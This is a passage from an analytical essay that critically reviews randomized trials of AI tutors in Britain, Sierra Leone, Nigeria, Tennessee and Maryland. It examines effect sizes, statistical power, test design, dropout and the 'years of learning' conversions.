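The advantage of the guiding questions is also uncertain. Its p-value was 0.048, just under the usual threshold, and the researchers had predicted no benefit. Participants with the tutor spent 13.3 minutes on the session, compared with about 7 in the other groups. Six more minutes of ordinary practice might have helped them as much.

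Eedi's second trial tests a broader kind of personalization. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), one group of students gets an AI tutor that is given only the current question, answer and misconception. Another group's AI tutor is also given the student's past performance and earlier misconceptions. The remaining students get either a human tutor or static content. Teachers still check every AI message.

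The design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial. Each student stays with one kind of help for the whole term, so effects can build up. After a chat, students answer a similar question instead of repeating the one they just discussed. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardized test from another company, which students take before and after the trial.

Eedi's *Launched* gives the final number of students as 1,525, at ten schools. The registration planned for 1,200, with 375 in each AI group and 225 with human tutors. If the first STAR test and other background data explain half the variance in the final scores, as Eedi Labs assume, the smallest difference between one AI group and the human group that the planned trial could reliably detect is

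2.8 × √(1/375 + 1/225) × √0.5 = 0.17 SD

The additional students lower this a little, but the trial could still miss a difference of 0.10 SD, the median effect in Kraft's collection. The trial may also have been too short, because it lasted only 12 weeks and Eedi's platform had shown no clear effect after six months in the earlier study. Eedi first promised results for the summer of 2026 and then for September, but does not appear to have published any by early December.

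*Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registered a larger and longer trial with about 15,000 pupils in 28 British schools, which started in September 2026 and will run for a school year. Some year groups get Eedi with AI dialogue after wrong answers, and others continue as usual. The trial will show whether the whole package works better than schools' usual practice, but not whether the AI dialogue works better than Eedi's older videos and exercises.

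### How AI help distorts estimates of what students know

Software that adapts to students has to estimate what they know from their answers. In the first Eedi trial, LearnLM's instructions changed with the student's predicted score on the current quiz. LearnLM was instructed to help with more advanced concepts if the predicted score was 80 percent or more, and to use brief, simple language if it was below 50 percent. If the prediction is too high, the tutor's help will be too advanced for the student.

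Bayesian knowledge tracing is a common way to make such estimates. It assumes that a student has either mastered a skill or not, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. It needs a starting probability and two error rates. The slip rate is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly, and the guess rate is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly. The method also uses the chance that the student learns the skill while practising, but the example below leaves this out.

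Suppose the starting probability of mastery is 0.40, the slip rate 0.10 and the guess rate 0.20. The student answers correctly. The probability that they have mastered the skill and answer correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that they haven't and answer correctly anyway is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. The new estimate of mastery is the first as a share of the total:

0.36/(0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

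Now suppose the student had an AI tutor's help, and that with this help 80 percent of students who haven't mastered the skill would answer correctly. The guess rate is then effectively 0.80, and the estimate should be

0.36/(0.36 + 0.60 × 0.80) = 0.36/0.84 = 0.43

A correct answer given with this help is almost no evidence of mastery. Software with no record of the help will still raise its estimate to 0.75, and the error grows with each answer. After three correct answers in a row, it will put the probability of mastery at 0.98, when it should be 0.49. If it moves students on at 0.95, this student will start the next topic with only about an even chance of having mastered this one.

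Data from the fence experiment suggest that answers given after help deserve less weight. Among participants with the AI tutor, each problem solved at the first attempt was associated with a test score 0.70 SD higher than an unsolved problem, compared with 0.41 SD higher for each problem solved with the tutor's help. Part of the reason, as Asher and colleagues point out, is probably that people who solved a problem alone knew more to begin with, but a knowledge estimate should pick up that difference.

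Software can adjust for help it provides by giving a higher guess rate to answers that followed a chat, or by counting only first attempts. It can't do this when a student copies the question into ChatGPT in another window. Raising the guess rate for everyone makes the estimate too low for students who worked alone and too high for those who had help. For example, if 30 percent of the students who haven't mastered the skill get outside help, the average guess rate becomes 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.38, and one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.61 whether or not the student had help.

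A short quiz in class, without devices, can show how far the software's estimates have drifted. If the software puts the average probability of mastery in a class at 0.90, then with the same slip and guess rates, 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 83 percent of the answers should be right. If only 55 percent are right, the share of students who have mastered the skill is closer to half.

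## Sierra Leone and Nigeria: who writes the test

In the Eedi trial, the questions that measured learning came from the platform that taught the students. Two trials in West Africa used separate tests. In Sierra Leone, an outside firm wrote the test for the trial. In Nigeria, students took one test made for the trial and another that their schools would have set anyway. AI tutoring appears to have helped in both countries, though probably by less than publicized.

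### Eight weeks of mathematics in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI ran their trial from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools. They tested Guided Learning, a setting that makes Google's Gemini app respond mostly with questions and hints instead of answers. They assigned half of the 48 classrooms, chosen at random within each school and grade, to use it in two of their four weekly mathematics lessons. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons, so both groups spent the same amount of time on mathematics.

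In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, students worked on it in pairs with Gemini on a shared tablet or computer, and the class then discussed what they had learned. All the teachers had the same day of training, and many taught classes in both groups.

The trial enrolled 1,763 students, counting everyone who took at least one of the two tests. The main analysis covers the 1,423 who took both, or 92 percent of those tested at the start. Oxford MeasurEd, the outside firm, scored both tests without knowing which students had used Gemini.

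The intent-to-treat effect, adjusted for students' first scores as Vickers and Altman recommend, was 0.258 SD, with a 95 percent interval from 0.027 to 0.488. Kraft would call 0.258 SD large, but the interval includes effects that a school would hardly notice. The Gemini classes started 0.17 SD behind, so the estimate depends on how the groups are compared. Comparing final scores alone gives an effect of 0.216 SD, which is not statistically significant, while comparing gains gives 0.317 SD.

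When Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga registered the trial in *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025), they calculated that it could reliably detect an effect as small as 0.257 SD, almost exactly the 0.258 SD it later found. But the estimate was less precise than they had planned. Its standard error was 0.115, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 2.8 × 0.115 = 0.32 SD or larger. An estimate had to exceed roughly 0.23 SD to be significant, so 0.258 is more likely to be too high than too low.

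Stronger students gained more. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in a student's first score. A student one SD above average would therefore gain about 0.45 SD from being in a Gemini class, compared with about 0.06 SD for a student one SD below average. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills held weaker students back, though students' initial English reading scores made no detectable difference to the effect.

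The effect also differed by grade, at about 0.35 SD in grade 8 and −0.08 SD in grade 7. The grade 7 result is nominally significant, but it comes from only 16 classrooms, and its standard error is implausibly small, at a third of that for the whole trial. Both grades took the same tests, so the questions may have been too hard for the younger students to show what they had learned. Either way, the trial provides no evidence that Gemini helped grade 7 students.

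### From 0.258 to 0.380

Google and Fab AI asked for 12 hours of Gemini use per student, and 69.0 percent of students in the Gemini classes reached that total. They estimate that completing the 12 hours raised scores by 0.380 SD. The calculation is close to a simple division:

0.258/0.69 = 0.37 SD

The same division for Contractor and Reyes's trial required only the plausible assumption that AI access does nothing for students who never use AI. Here, it requires assuming that Gemini did nothing for students who used it for less than 12 hours. The calculation treats a student with 11 hours of use as having had none, and adds any benefit they got to the estimated effect for students who reached 12.

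If students below the threshold gained half as much as those above it, the effect on students who reached 12 hours would be 0.258/(0.69 + 0.31 × 0.5) = 0.31 SD. Google and Fab AI also estimate that each hour adds 0.016 SD. If every hour helps equally, 12 hours would add 12 × 0.016 = 0.19 SD, half of the 0.380 SD they report for completing 12 hours. The estimates differ partly because many students went well past 12 hours. The average in Gemini classes was about 15.

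I would use the 0.258 SD, which requires none of these assumptions.

### What did Gemini add?

The trial compared ordinary lessons with a package that included Gemini. Students in the Gemini classes also worked in pairs, used computers or tablets, and followed a fixed lesson structure. Their teachers wrote starting prompts and questions in advance. Each school had a field monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Some teachers said students rushed to class for the Gemini lessons, so some of the effect may have come from the excitement of using a tablet.

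Google and Fab AI acknowledge this, and say the teachers' contribution was just as essential as Gemini's. Giving all teachers the same training was sensible, but control classes did not necessarily get the same kind of lessons. A third group could have had the same lesson structure and worked in pairs on printed problems, and a fourth could have used ordinary exercises on tablets. Without these groups, the trial can't show how much of the effect would remain if a school bought Gemini but skipped the preparation, or reorganized its lessons without buying anything.

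In focus groups, one teacher of a control class described organizing extra lessons outside school hours, and some teachers from the two groups planned lessons together. Both may have made the effect look smaller.

Students seem to have used Gemini quite differently from how the Turkish students used GPT Base. In the chat logs, only 5 percent of the messages were in conversations aimed at getting answers, and 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions. Another Gemini model classified the chats to produce these figures. Because students shared devices, the researchers couldn't check whether those who used Gemini in this way learned more.

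### Six weeks of English in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank working paper, reports a trial of an after-school program that gave students extra English lessons at nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them an opening prompt and kept them on task.

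About half of the eligible students volunteered. The researchers randomly offered places to 657 of them and used the other 671 as a control group. The program offered twelve 90-minute sessions, so a student who attended them all got 18 more hours of supervised English practice than the control group. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains the results, because studies of human tutoring find little benefit in large groups. They may be right, but 18 hours of practice could help even if the teacher does very little.

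Experts wrote the trial's final test based on the Nigerian curriculum. Most of its questions were about English, but it also had sections on AI and basic digital skills. The schools' regular English exam covered more than the six weeks of the program.

| Measure | Who set it | Effect | Effect after weighting for dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole test | Experts, for the trial | 0.31 SD | 0.27 SD |
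| English section | Experts, for the trial | 0.24 SD | 0.19 SD |
| AI section | Experts, for the trial | 0.31 SD | 0.30 SD |
| Digital skills section | Experts, for the trial | 0.14 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Regular English exam | The schools | 0.21 SD | 0.13 SD |

The headline figure of 0.31 SD is for the whole test. But the program's first session introduced students to Copilot and warned them about AI's errors and biases, and every session gave them practice on a computer. The control group had none of this, so we would expect students in the program to know more about AI after six weeks of using an AI tool. For a school that wants to improve its students' English, the English section and the regular exam are much more relevant.

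Dropout makes all these numbers less certain. Of the students offered a place, 64 percent took the final test, compared with 50 percent of the control group. The estimates in the last column of the table give more weight to students who resemble those who didn't take it. With this weighting, the effect on the regular exam falls by a third, although De Simone and colleagues describe the effects as largely unchanged.

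*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* also calculates a worst case by removing enough high scorers from the tutored group to offset its lower dropout. The effect on English is still 0.20 SD, which is surprisingly high. The main analysis includes 52 percent of the tutored group and 46 percent of the control group, so matching the two means removing about one in eight tutored students. If scores follow a bell curve, removing the top eighth would lower the tutored group's average by about 0.2 SD, eliminating most of the effect. In a World Bank review, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code and reproduced every result. This makes a copying error unlikely, but it doesn't show that the method handled the dropout properly.

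The result also depends heavily on one school, which had about a third of the students. Without it, the effect on the whole test is 0.16 SD and no longer significant at the usual level. As in Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more.

### Tests that match the teaching

The AI section of the Nigerian test covered content that only the treated group had studied. Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, call this kind of test a treatment-inherent measure. In reviews of reading and mathematics programs, these measures produced much larger effects than tests of content that both groups had studied. Slavin and Madden recommend leaving them out of reviews of what works, or at least reporting them separately.

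A test can favour a program even when both groups have studied the subject. Suppose a tutor helps students get one more answer right on ten questions about ratios. If scores on those questions have an SD of 2.5, the effect is 1/2.5 = 0.40 SD. A 40-question exam might include the same ten questions and have an SD of 8. If the tutor makes no difference on the other 30 questions, the effect on the exam is 1/8 = 0.13 SD, even though the students have learned the same amount.

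Researchers who write their own tests ask about what their program teaches, and may use the same wording as its lessons. *How Methodological Features Affect Effect Sizes in Education* (Cheung and Slavin, 2016) covers 645 evaluations of reading, mathematics and science programs. Effects were about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent ones. They were also about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, so who wrote the test may not explain the whole difference. Later reviews that accounted for other study features still found larger effects on experimenter-made tests.

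*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* (Gilbert and Soland, 2026) gives the most recent estimate of the gap, 0.14 SD, based on students' answers to individual questions in 32 randomized trials. The gap may exist because researchers' tests include a few questions that fit the program unusually well. Effects did tend to be larger on tests where they varied more from question to question, but accounting for this only reduced the gap to 0.12 SD.

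Hiring Oxford MeasurEd therefore solved only part of the problem. An outside firm has less reason to favour the program and is less likely to repeat its wording. But the firm still wrote the test for this trial, and half of the questions covered topics taught during those weeks. Gilbert and Soland count a test as independent only if it was not developed specifically for the study, so they would class this one as researcher-developed. Subtracting their average gap of 0.14 SD from the trial's result of 0.258 SD would leave about 0.12 SD. That is a very rough guess, because the gap varies from trial to trial.

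A test of recent lessons is fair if the control classes covered the same topics, and a very broad test can miss real learning. It would help to know whether students improved on both halves of the test. Google and Fab AI planned to estimate separate effects for five areas of mathematics, but dropped this because the test had too few questions on each.

Nigeria's regular exam is the most independent test in either trial. The effect on it was nearly as large as on the English section, which suggests that students learned some English that was useful beyond the program's own test. After weighting for dropout, the 95 percent interval for the effect on the regular exam runs from about 0.02 to 0.25 SD, so the benefit could be very small.

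Who runs a trial can matter as well as who writes the test. *Average Effect Sizes in Developer-Commissioned and Independent Evaluations* (Wolf et al., 2020) found substantially larger effects when a program's developer had carried out or commissioned the evaluation. Staff at Google, which makes Gemini, led the writing of the Sierra Leone report. Registering the analysis in advance and having outsiders score the tests reduce the risk of bias, but an independent trial would be more convincing.

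### Years of learning

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, reports a gain of 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. For students who met the 12-hour target, it reports 1.8 to 2.5 years. Google mentions only the larger figure on a product page.

The conversion matches one proposed by Evans and Yuan (2019), in *Equivalent Years of Schooling*, who wanted to help finance ministers and parents understand effects reported in SD. They used reading tests taken by urban adults aged 15 to 64 in Bolivia, Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and Vietnam. Each additional year of schooling, up to twelve, was associated with a reading score 0.15 to 0.21 SD higher. Dividing the Sierra Leone effect by these numbers gives

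0.258/0.21 = 1.2 years

0.258/0.15 = 1.7 years

The division treats an SD of teenagers' mathematics scores as equivalent to an SD of adults' reading scores. But students in two neighbouring grades are probably more alike than adults with one to twelve years of schooling. If the adults' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely on a common scale, the gain would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.1 years. That estimate would still assume that a year of reading is comparable to a year of mathematics.

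Many of the adults had also left school long before they took the test, so the 0.15 to 0.21 SD reflects what people still knew years later. The trial tested students at the end of the program. A fair comparison would use what those students remember as adults, which nobody knows yet.

The less students normally learn in a year, the more years any given gain is worth. Evans and Yuan estimate that a year of school in Finland adds about 0.3 SD in reading, and by that standard the Sierra Leone effect is 0.9 years. The trial's own control group improved by only 0.007 SD over the term. At that rate, a 36-week school year would add 0.028 SD, and the effect of Gemini would be worth nine years. Nobody should believe that number, but it uses the same arithmetic and, unlike the published one, is based on the same students, subject and test. (The control group's progress is also very uncertain, and could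 have been well above or below zero.)

The range of 1.2–1.7 years reflects only the two estimates of how much a year of school adds. Including the uncertainty about Gemini's effect would widen it to 0.1–3.3 years.

De Simone and colleagues use the same method to convert their English result into 1.5 years of schooling and their whole-test result into two. Because the whole test also covers AI and computers, they are converting knowledge of those subjects into years of ordinary school, using a scale based on adults' reading. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported the range of 1.5 to 2 years as progress made in six weeks.

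De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full school year of the program, at the attendance they observed, would raise scores by 1.55 SD. Their conversion implies about 6.5 years of schooling per SD, so the predicted gain would equal about ten years of school in one. The prediction depends on every session helping as much as the last, which a six-week trial can't establish.

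## Tennessee middle schools and a US university: AI tutors in ordinary courses

In most of the trials so far, someone made sure that students used the AI tutor. If a school simply adds one to its ordinary courses, students may rarely use it. In Tennessee, middle school students with an AI tutor improved slightly more in mathematics than other students, but rarely asked the tutor anything. At the University of Maryland, students whose instructors offered a chatbot got lower grades, even though only about 15 percent used it.

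### Two years of remedial mathematics

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, an AI tutor that appears beside the exercises on the online learning platform Khan Academy. Like GPT Tutor in Turkey, it asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The trial ran from 2024 to 2026 in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in mathematics attend daily small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grade levels to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial lessons.

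The outcome was MAP, a standard test that the district gives all its students three times a year. Gilbert and Soland would count it as independent, since nobody wrote it for the trial. But Khan Academy used students' MAP scores to choose their exercises in the four areas of mathematics that MAP covers, so the practice matched the test unusually well. The researchers also registered Tennessee's state test, which has no such link to the exercises, as a main outcome. The August 2026 version of the paper does not yet include the state test results.

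Students leave the remedial sessions once their scores are high enough. If the program works, the students it has helped most will leave, and comparing only those who remain will understate its effect. Oreopoulos and Low avoided this bias by following everyone who had ever started. As a result, 40 percent of the students in the last term's sample no longer attended the sessions, which dilutes the intent-to-treat effect.

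| Effect on mathematics scores | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Per term | 1.3 national percentile ranks (0.04 SD) |
| First school year | 0.02 SD |
| Second school year | 0.08 SD |
| Average school year | 0.06 SD |
| Second school year, for students who attended throughout | 0.14 SD |

The last figure, 0.14 SD, is the second-year effect divided by 61 percent, the share of their terms that students spent in the sessions. It is too high if students kept some of the benefit after they left, because the calculation assumes they kept none.

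Kraft would call an effect of 0.06 or 0.08 SD medium-sized, and the program cost only about $15 per student per year. But the estimates are barely distinguishable from zero. The 95 percent interval for the second year runs from 0.004 to 0.164 SD, and the average over both years is not significant at the usual level. The estimated effect was larger in the second year, perhaps because students practised for almost twice as long, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

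The effect size also depends on which students' scores are used to calculate the SD. The figures above use all students in the schools. Remedial students' scores are less spread out, so dividing by the control group's SD instead raises the second-year effect from 0.08 to 0.12 SD.

### Did Khanmigo add anything?

Fourteen of the 18 schools already used other practice software in at least some of their usual remedial sessions. The trial therefore compared the combination of Khan Academy, exercises chosen from each student's MAP scores, and Khanmigo with a mixture of worksheets, teaching and other practice software. To isolate Khanmigo's effect, the researchers would have needed a third group that used Khan Academy with the tutor switched off.

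Oreopoulos and Low instead turn to an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, in which Taryn Eames and colleagues used differences in practice between classrooms to estimate its effect on the same test. An hour of practice added 0.0047 SD on average, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that converted practice into mastered skills most efficiently. Students in the Tennessee program averaged 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone would predict a gain between

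10.8 × 0.0047 = 0.05 SD

10.8 × 0.0086 = 0.09 SD

The trial's estimate of 0.08 SD falls inside this range, so practice alone could explain it, though Khanmigo may also have contributed. If practice alone had an effect of 0.05 SD, the trial's confidence interval is consistent with Khanmigo having added up to 0.11 SD or subtracted up to 0.05 SD. The comparison also assumes that an hour on Khan Academy replaced something equally useful in both studies. In Tennessee, it replaced other remedial mathematics, often on similar software.

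The researchers also looked for a link between chats and scores among the students who had Khanmigo. Students who mastered more skills per week scored higher. After adjusting for skills mastered, the researchers found that students who chatted more did not score higher. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because the adjustment removes any benefit that comes from chats helping students master skills. Students may also chat more when they are struggling, which would make chatting look less useful than it is.

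A smaller companion experiment in the same district randomized access to an AI tutor to separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice. Oreopoulos and Low report that the tutor helped students get the next question right. Its estimated effect on a short test a week later was positive but small, and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

### What students asked the tutor

The best evidence that Khanmigo contributed little is that students seldom wrote to it. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Although 96 percent of them messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median student did so on only a third of practice days. Even in exercise sessions where they made a mistake, students messaged it just 17 percent of the time.

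More than half of all sessions contained a mistake, though students could presumably fix many of these without a tutor. Only 14.5 percent of the messages students did send contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Another 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts such as "Help me check my answer", 13 percent were minimal replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9 percent were off topic, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

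The largest group, at 39 percent, consisted of bare answers to Khanmigo's questions. These are hard to interpret because "10, 6" is a good reply when a tutor asks for the side lengths of a rectangle, whether the student thought hard or guessed. A count of messages with visible reasoning will therefore miss some of the thinking that a tutor prompts.

At first, students had to click to open Khanmigo's window. In January 2026, Khan Academy made it open by default, and the researchers found no detectable change in how often students wrote. The company later redesigned the software to bring Khanmigo into students' practice automatically, after its leadership acknowledged that the tutor had been "a non-event" for most students. The trial ended before its schools got that version.

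### Weak tutor or unused tutor?

A small effect can mean that a tutor teaches badly or that students don't use it. Suppose that discussing every mistake with Khanmigo would raise scores by 0.29 SD a year, the average effect of human tutoring in Nickow and colleagues' review. If the benefit is proportional to use, students who discuss 17 percent of their mistakes would gain only 0.29 × 0.17 = 0.05 SD. The Tennessee trial's estimate for an average year has a standard error of 0.035 SD, so the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.10 SD or larger. Even an equally precise trial with the missing third group would probably not detect the 0.05 SD gain, although discussing mistakes with Khanmigo would be as effective as human tutoring in this example.

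Low use makes harm hard to detect in the same way. GPT Base lowered Turkish students' exam scores by 0.19 SD. With use this low, the same chatbot might lower them by 0.03 SD, and a school would conclude it was harmless. The harm would appear only after the school got students to use the chatbot more. Khanmigo withholds answers, so it is less likely to do this kind of damage, but the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if students used it after every mistake.

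The intent-to-treat effect of 0.06 SD is the right number for a district deciding whether to buy the program, but it doesn't measure how well AI tutors teach.

Encouraging students to use an AI tutor can raise use, but sometimes by too little to matter. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary school students. All the students had the tutor and scheduled time to use it. Some, chosen at random, also had a human helper who kept them motivated and dealt with technical problems but did not teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other.

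| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Students without a helper who ever used the tutor | 61% | 53% |
| Their average weekly use, counting those who never used it | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | 1.0 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Effect of a helper on reading scores (not significant) | −0.05 SD | −0.13 SD |

Students with helpers also read 71 percent more stories in District A and 80 percent more in the other district. In District A, the increase was only from 0.28 to 0.48 stories a week. The tutor's provider recommends at least 30 minutes of use a week, and no group's average came close.

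Reading scores didn't improve, which is unsurprising. In District B, where helpers made more difference, they added about 98 minutes of use over the whole trial. At the rate per hour that Oreopoulos and Low found for mathematics, this would raise scores by about 0.01 SD, while the trial could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 SD or more. These trials show that helpers can get children to use a tutor a little more. They can't show whether children who use it a lot learn to read better, and they weren't designed to measure the tutor's effect, since both groups had it.

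### Why not just look at the students who used it?

When few students use a tutor, looking only at those who did can make it seem more effective than it is. In the trials by Robinson and colleagues, for example, children who used the reading tutor tended to be higher achieving to begin with.

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI tutor for mathematics, in which about 6,000 middle school students in Arizona had access to the tutor. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study did not randomly assign students to use it more or less, so the heavier users may have been keener on mathematics.

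Whether students used Goblins enough depends on the threshold. Half reached two problems a week, which would be unusually good for educational software, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. A company that chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make its product look both popular and effective.

### Lower grades at Maryland

Jing Liu, who worked on the Goblins study, also led a randomized trial at the University of Maryland, where the provost wanted evidence before offering a new chatbot to all 40,000 students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports an unflattering result.

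The chatbot, called the Virtual Study Assistant, ran on GPT-4o and answered questions using materials from the course website. Thirty instructors took part in autumn 2025, with 2,379 students in subjects from biology to English. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of the 30 to offer the assistant.

Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 SD lower where students had the assistant. Across all courses the difference was 0.29 SD, with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, according to a conference version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Homework scores were no better, and possibly worse. Students with access were also active on the course website on fewer days (−0.51 SD) and took part less in discussions, quizzes and assignments (−0.90 SD). The estimated loss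 in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

These are huge effects for a tool that most students ignored. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access used the assistant even once, and about 40 percent of those had just one session. Suppose the same share used it in the sections that taught the same course, and that it affected only the students who used it. Their grades would have had to fall by

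0.37/0.15 = 2.5 SD

That would move an average student to roughly the bottom 1 percent of the class. For participation in online activities, the same division gives a fall of 6 SD, which is implausible. Low use makes the small effect in Tennessee hard to interpret and the large effect at Maryland hard to believe.

Bartanen, an education professor, argues that one could reasonably dismiss the findings on these grounds alone. He also objects to the word "tutoring". Only two instructors ended the semester with the assistant in its tutor mode, which guides students towards an answer, while the default mode simply gave answers. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on a student's own work.

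The second objection is hard to dispute, and Liu and colleagues say that their findings concern the assistant as the university set it up, not AI tutoring that guides students more. The first objection is less conclusive, because randomly offering a chatbot could change a course even for students who never open it. The University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access and didn't use the chatbot, so any real effect on them must have come from something other than using it.

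### What does a course grade measure?

In the Turkish trial, independent graders marked the same exam for every group. A final course grade is much less standardized. It usually mixes exams with homework, quizzes and attendance, and each instructor decides how to weigh and mark them. An instructor who grades on a curve will give about the same average grade whether students learned a lot or a little. Instructors at Maryland also knew whether they were offering the assistant, which could have influenced how they taught and marked.

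Grades may also include work that students did with other AI tools. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) surveyed 15 instructors about how they had responded to AI. Thirteen had changed their courses, mostly by moving work and tests into the classroom and asking for more conceptual reasoning. After language models appeared, average grades rose by 0.25 grade points in the courses of the two instructors who had changed nothing, compared with 0.01 in the others. Two instructors are far too few to settle the question, but the larger rise in their courses probably doesn't mean that their students learned more.

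This suggests one way the Maryland result could be real without the assistant harming anyone's learning. Instructors who offered the assistant received guidance and weekly emails about using it. If these made them think harder about AI, some may have replaced online homework with tests in class. Activity on the website would then fall. Grades would fall too, because students could no longer get help from ChatGPT. Both changes would affect even students who never used the assistant. This is speculation, but the researchers could check it by counting the online assignments and quizzes in each section.

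A more worrying possibility is that students took the university's chatbot as permission to use ChatGPT for everything, and learned less as a result. Liu and colleagues say that the wider availability of AI matters for interpreting their results. To help distinguish these explanations, all sections of a course could take the same exam without AI, marked by someone who didn't know which students had the assistant. Students would do worse on it if they had learned less, but not if they had only faced stricter assignments.

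### Thirty instructors

Chance may explain part of the difference in grades. The trial has 2,379 students, but it randomized 30 instructors, and some instructors grade more generously than others. Suppose the correlation between the grades of two students with the same instructor is 0.15. With about 79 students per instructor, the design effect is 1 + 78 × 0.15 = 12.7, so the students provide about as much information as 187 who had been assigned individually. The smallest effect the trial can reliably detect is then

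5.6/√187 = 0.41 SD

Under the same assumption, the standard error is about 0.15 SD, so the overall estimate of 0.29 SD is only about two standard errors from zero. Comparing instructors who teach the same course should reduce the differences between them and make the estimate more precise. But the exact-match sample, which produced the larger estimate of 0.37 SD, has fewer instructors, so each one affects the result more.

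The number of instructors is slightly unclear. EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, a conference session description, refers to a study with over 40 instructors and 3,000 students. These larger numbers may include people who signed up but never took part. If instructors instead left after learning which group they were in, the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Less clicking or less studying?

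Chance is a less convincing explanation for the drop in online activity. Even if all the variation in activity came from instructors, the standard error with 15 instructors in each group would be √(2/15) = 0.37 SD, so a drop of 0.90 SD would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. These courses probably did differ in some way, although the difference may not have been in how much students studied.

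The website records only what students do on it, so a student who downloads the slides once and spends ten hours with them appears less active than one who opens the same page every day. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that looking up a deadline with the assistant instead of the course page also reduces page views without reducing study. They are more worried by the fall in discussion posts, submissions and quizzes, which the assistant wasn't meant to replace. But these depend heavily on the instructor, who may set a few tests on paper instead of many quizzes online.

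In the survey, students who used the assistant were more likely than their classmates to say they asked the instructor fewer questions and sent fewer emails. It is unclear from the survey whether the assistant replaced the instructor or whether students who dislike asking people for help prefer a chatbot. Students with weaker high school grades also tended to use the assistant more, the reverse of the pattern in the elementary schools. Comparing users with non-users would therefore tend to make this tool look worse than it is.

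### Access and instructions

Liu and colleagues had apparently not replied publicly to Bartanen by early December. Liu told Barshay, in an article published after the critique, that AI in education is neither "all good" nor "all bad". Jennifer King Rice, the provost and a co-author of the paper, had already described the findings more cautiously than the abstract does. In Palmer (2026), *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, she says, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put a wider rollout on hold.

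This result is not directly comparable with the gains of 0.26 to 0.32 SD that Li and colleagues found in their trial at 19 universities, because the trials differ in both the test and the treatment. Li and colleagues used exams without AI, and their 42 instructors designed tools for particular purposes in their own courses. Most Maryland instructors left a general assistant on its default setting. Either difference could explain the opposite results.

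*Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026) reports an experiment in an econometrics course. Encouraging students to use a course assistant raised their use of it but not their midterm scores. Guidance on how to use it improved their final exam results.

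## Learning records from before and after ChatGPT

The trials in Tennessee and Maryland measured the effects of schools giving students a particular tool. Many students already use ChatGPT and similar chatbots for schoolwork on their own initiative, and the effects may take years to appear, which is longer than most trials last. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers with strong causal evidence among more than 800, and much of the research they reviewed measured only short-term outcomes.

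A long trial would also need a group that goes without AI. Contractor and Reyes kept students from using AI for 35 minutes by having them put their phones away and posting proctors in the room. Nobody can do that for two years with teenagers who do their homework at home, so researchers look for quasi-experiments in records that schools and software companies already keep. Two large studies of this kind came out in June 2026. Both concern general chatbots that students chose for themselves, rather than tutors designed to teach.

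### Comparing changes instead of scores

Both studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose some students in a school start using a chatbot over the summer and others don't. Their average exam scores are:

| | Spring | Autumn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started using a chatbot | 64 | 60 | −4 |
| Did not start | 62 | 65 | +3 |
| Difference | +2 | −5 | −7 |

Comparing the autumn scores gives a loss of 5 points, but this ignores the users' 2-point lead in the spring. Looking only at the users' own scores gives a loss of 4 points, but everyone else improved by 3 over the same months, perhaps because the autumn exam was easier. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

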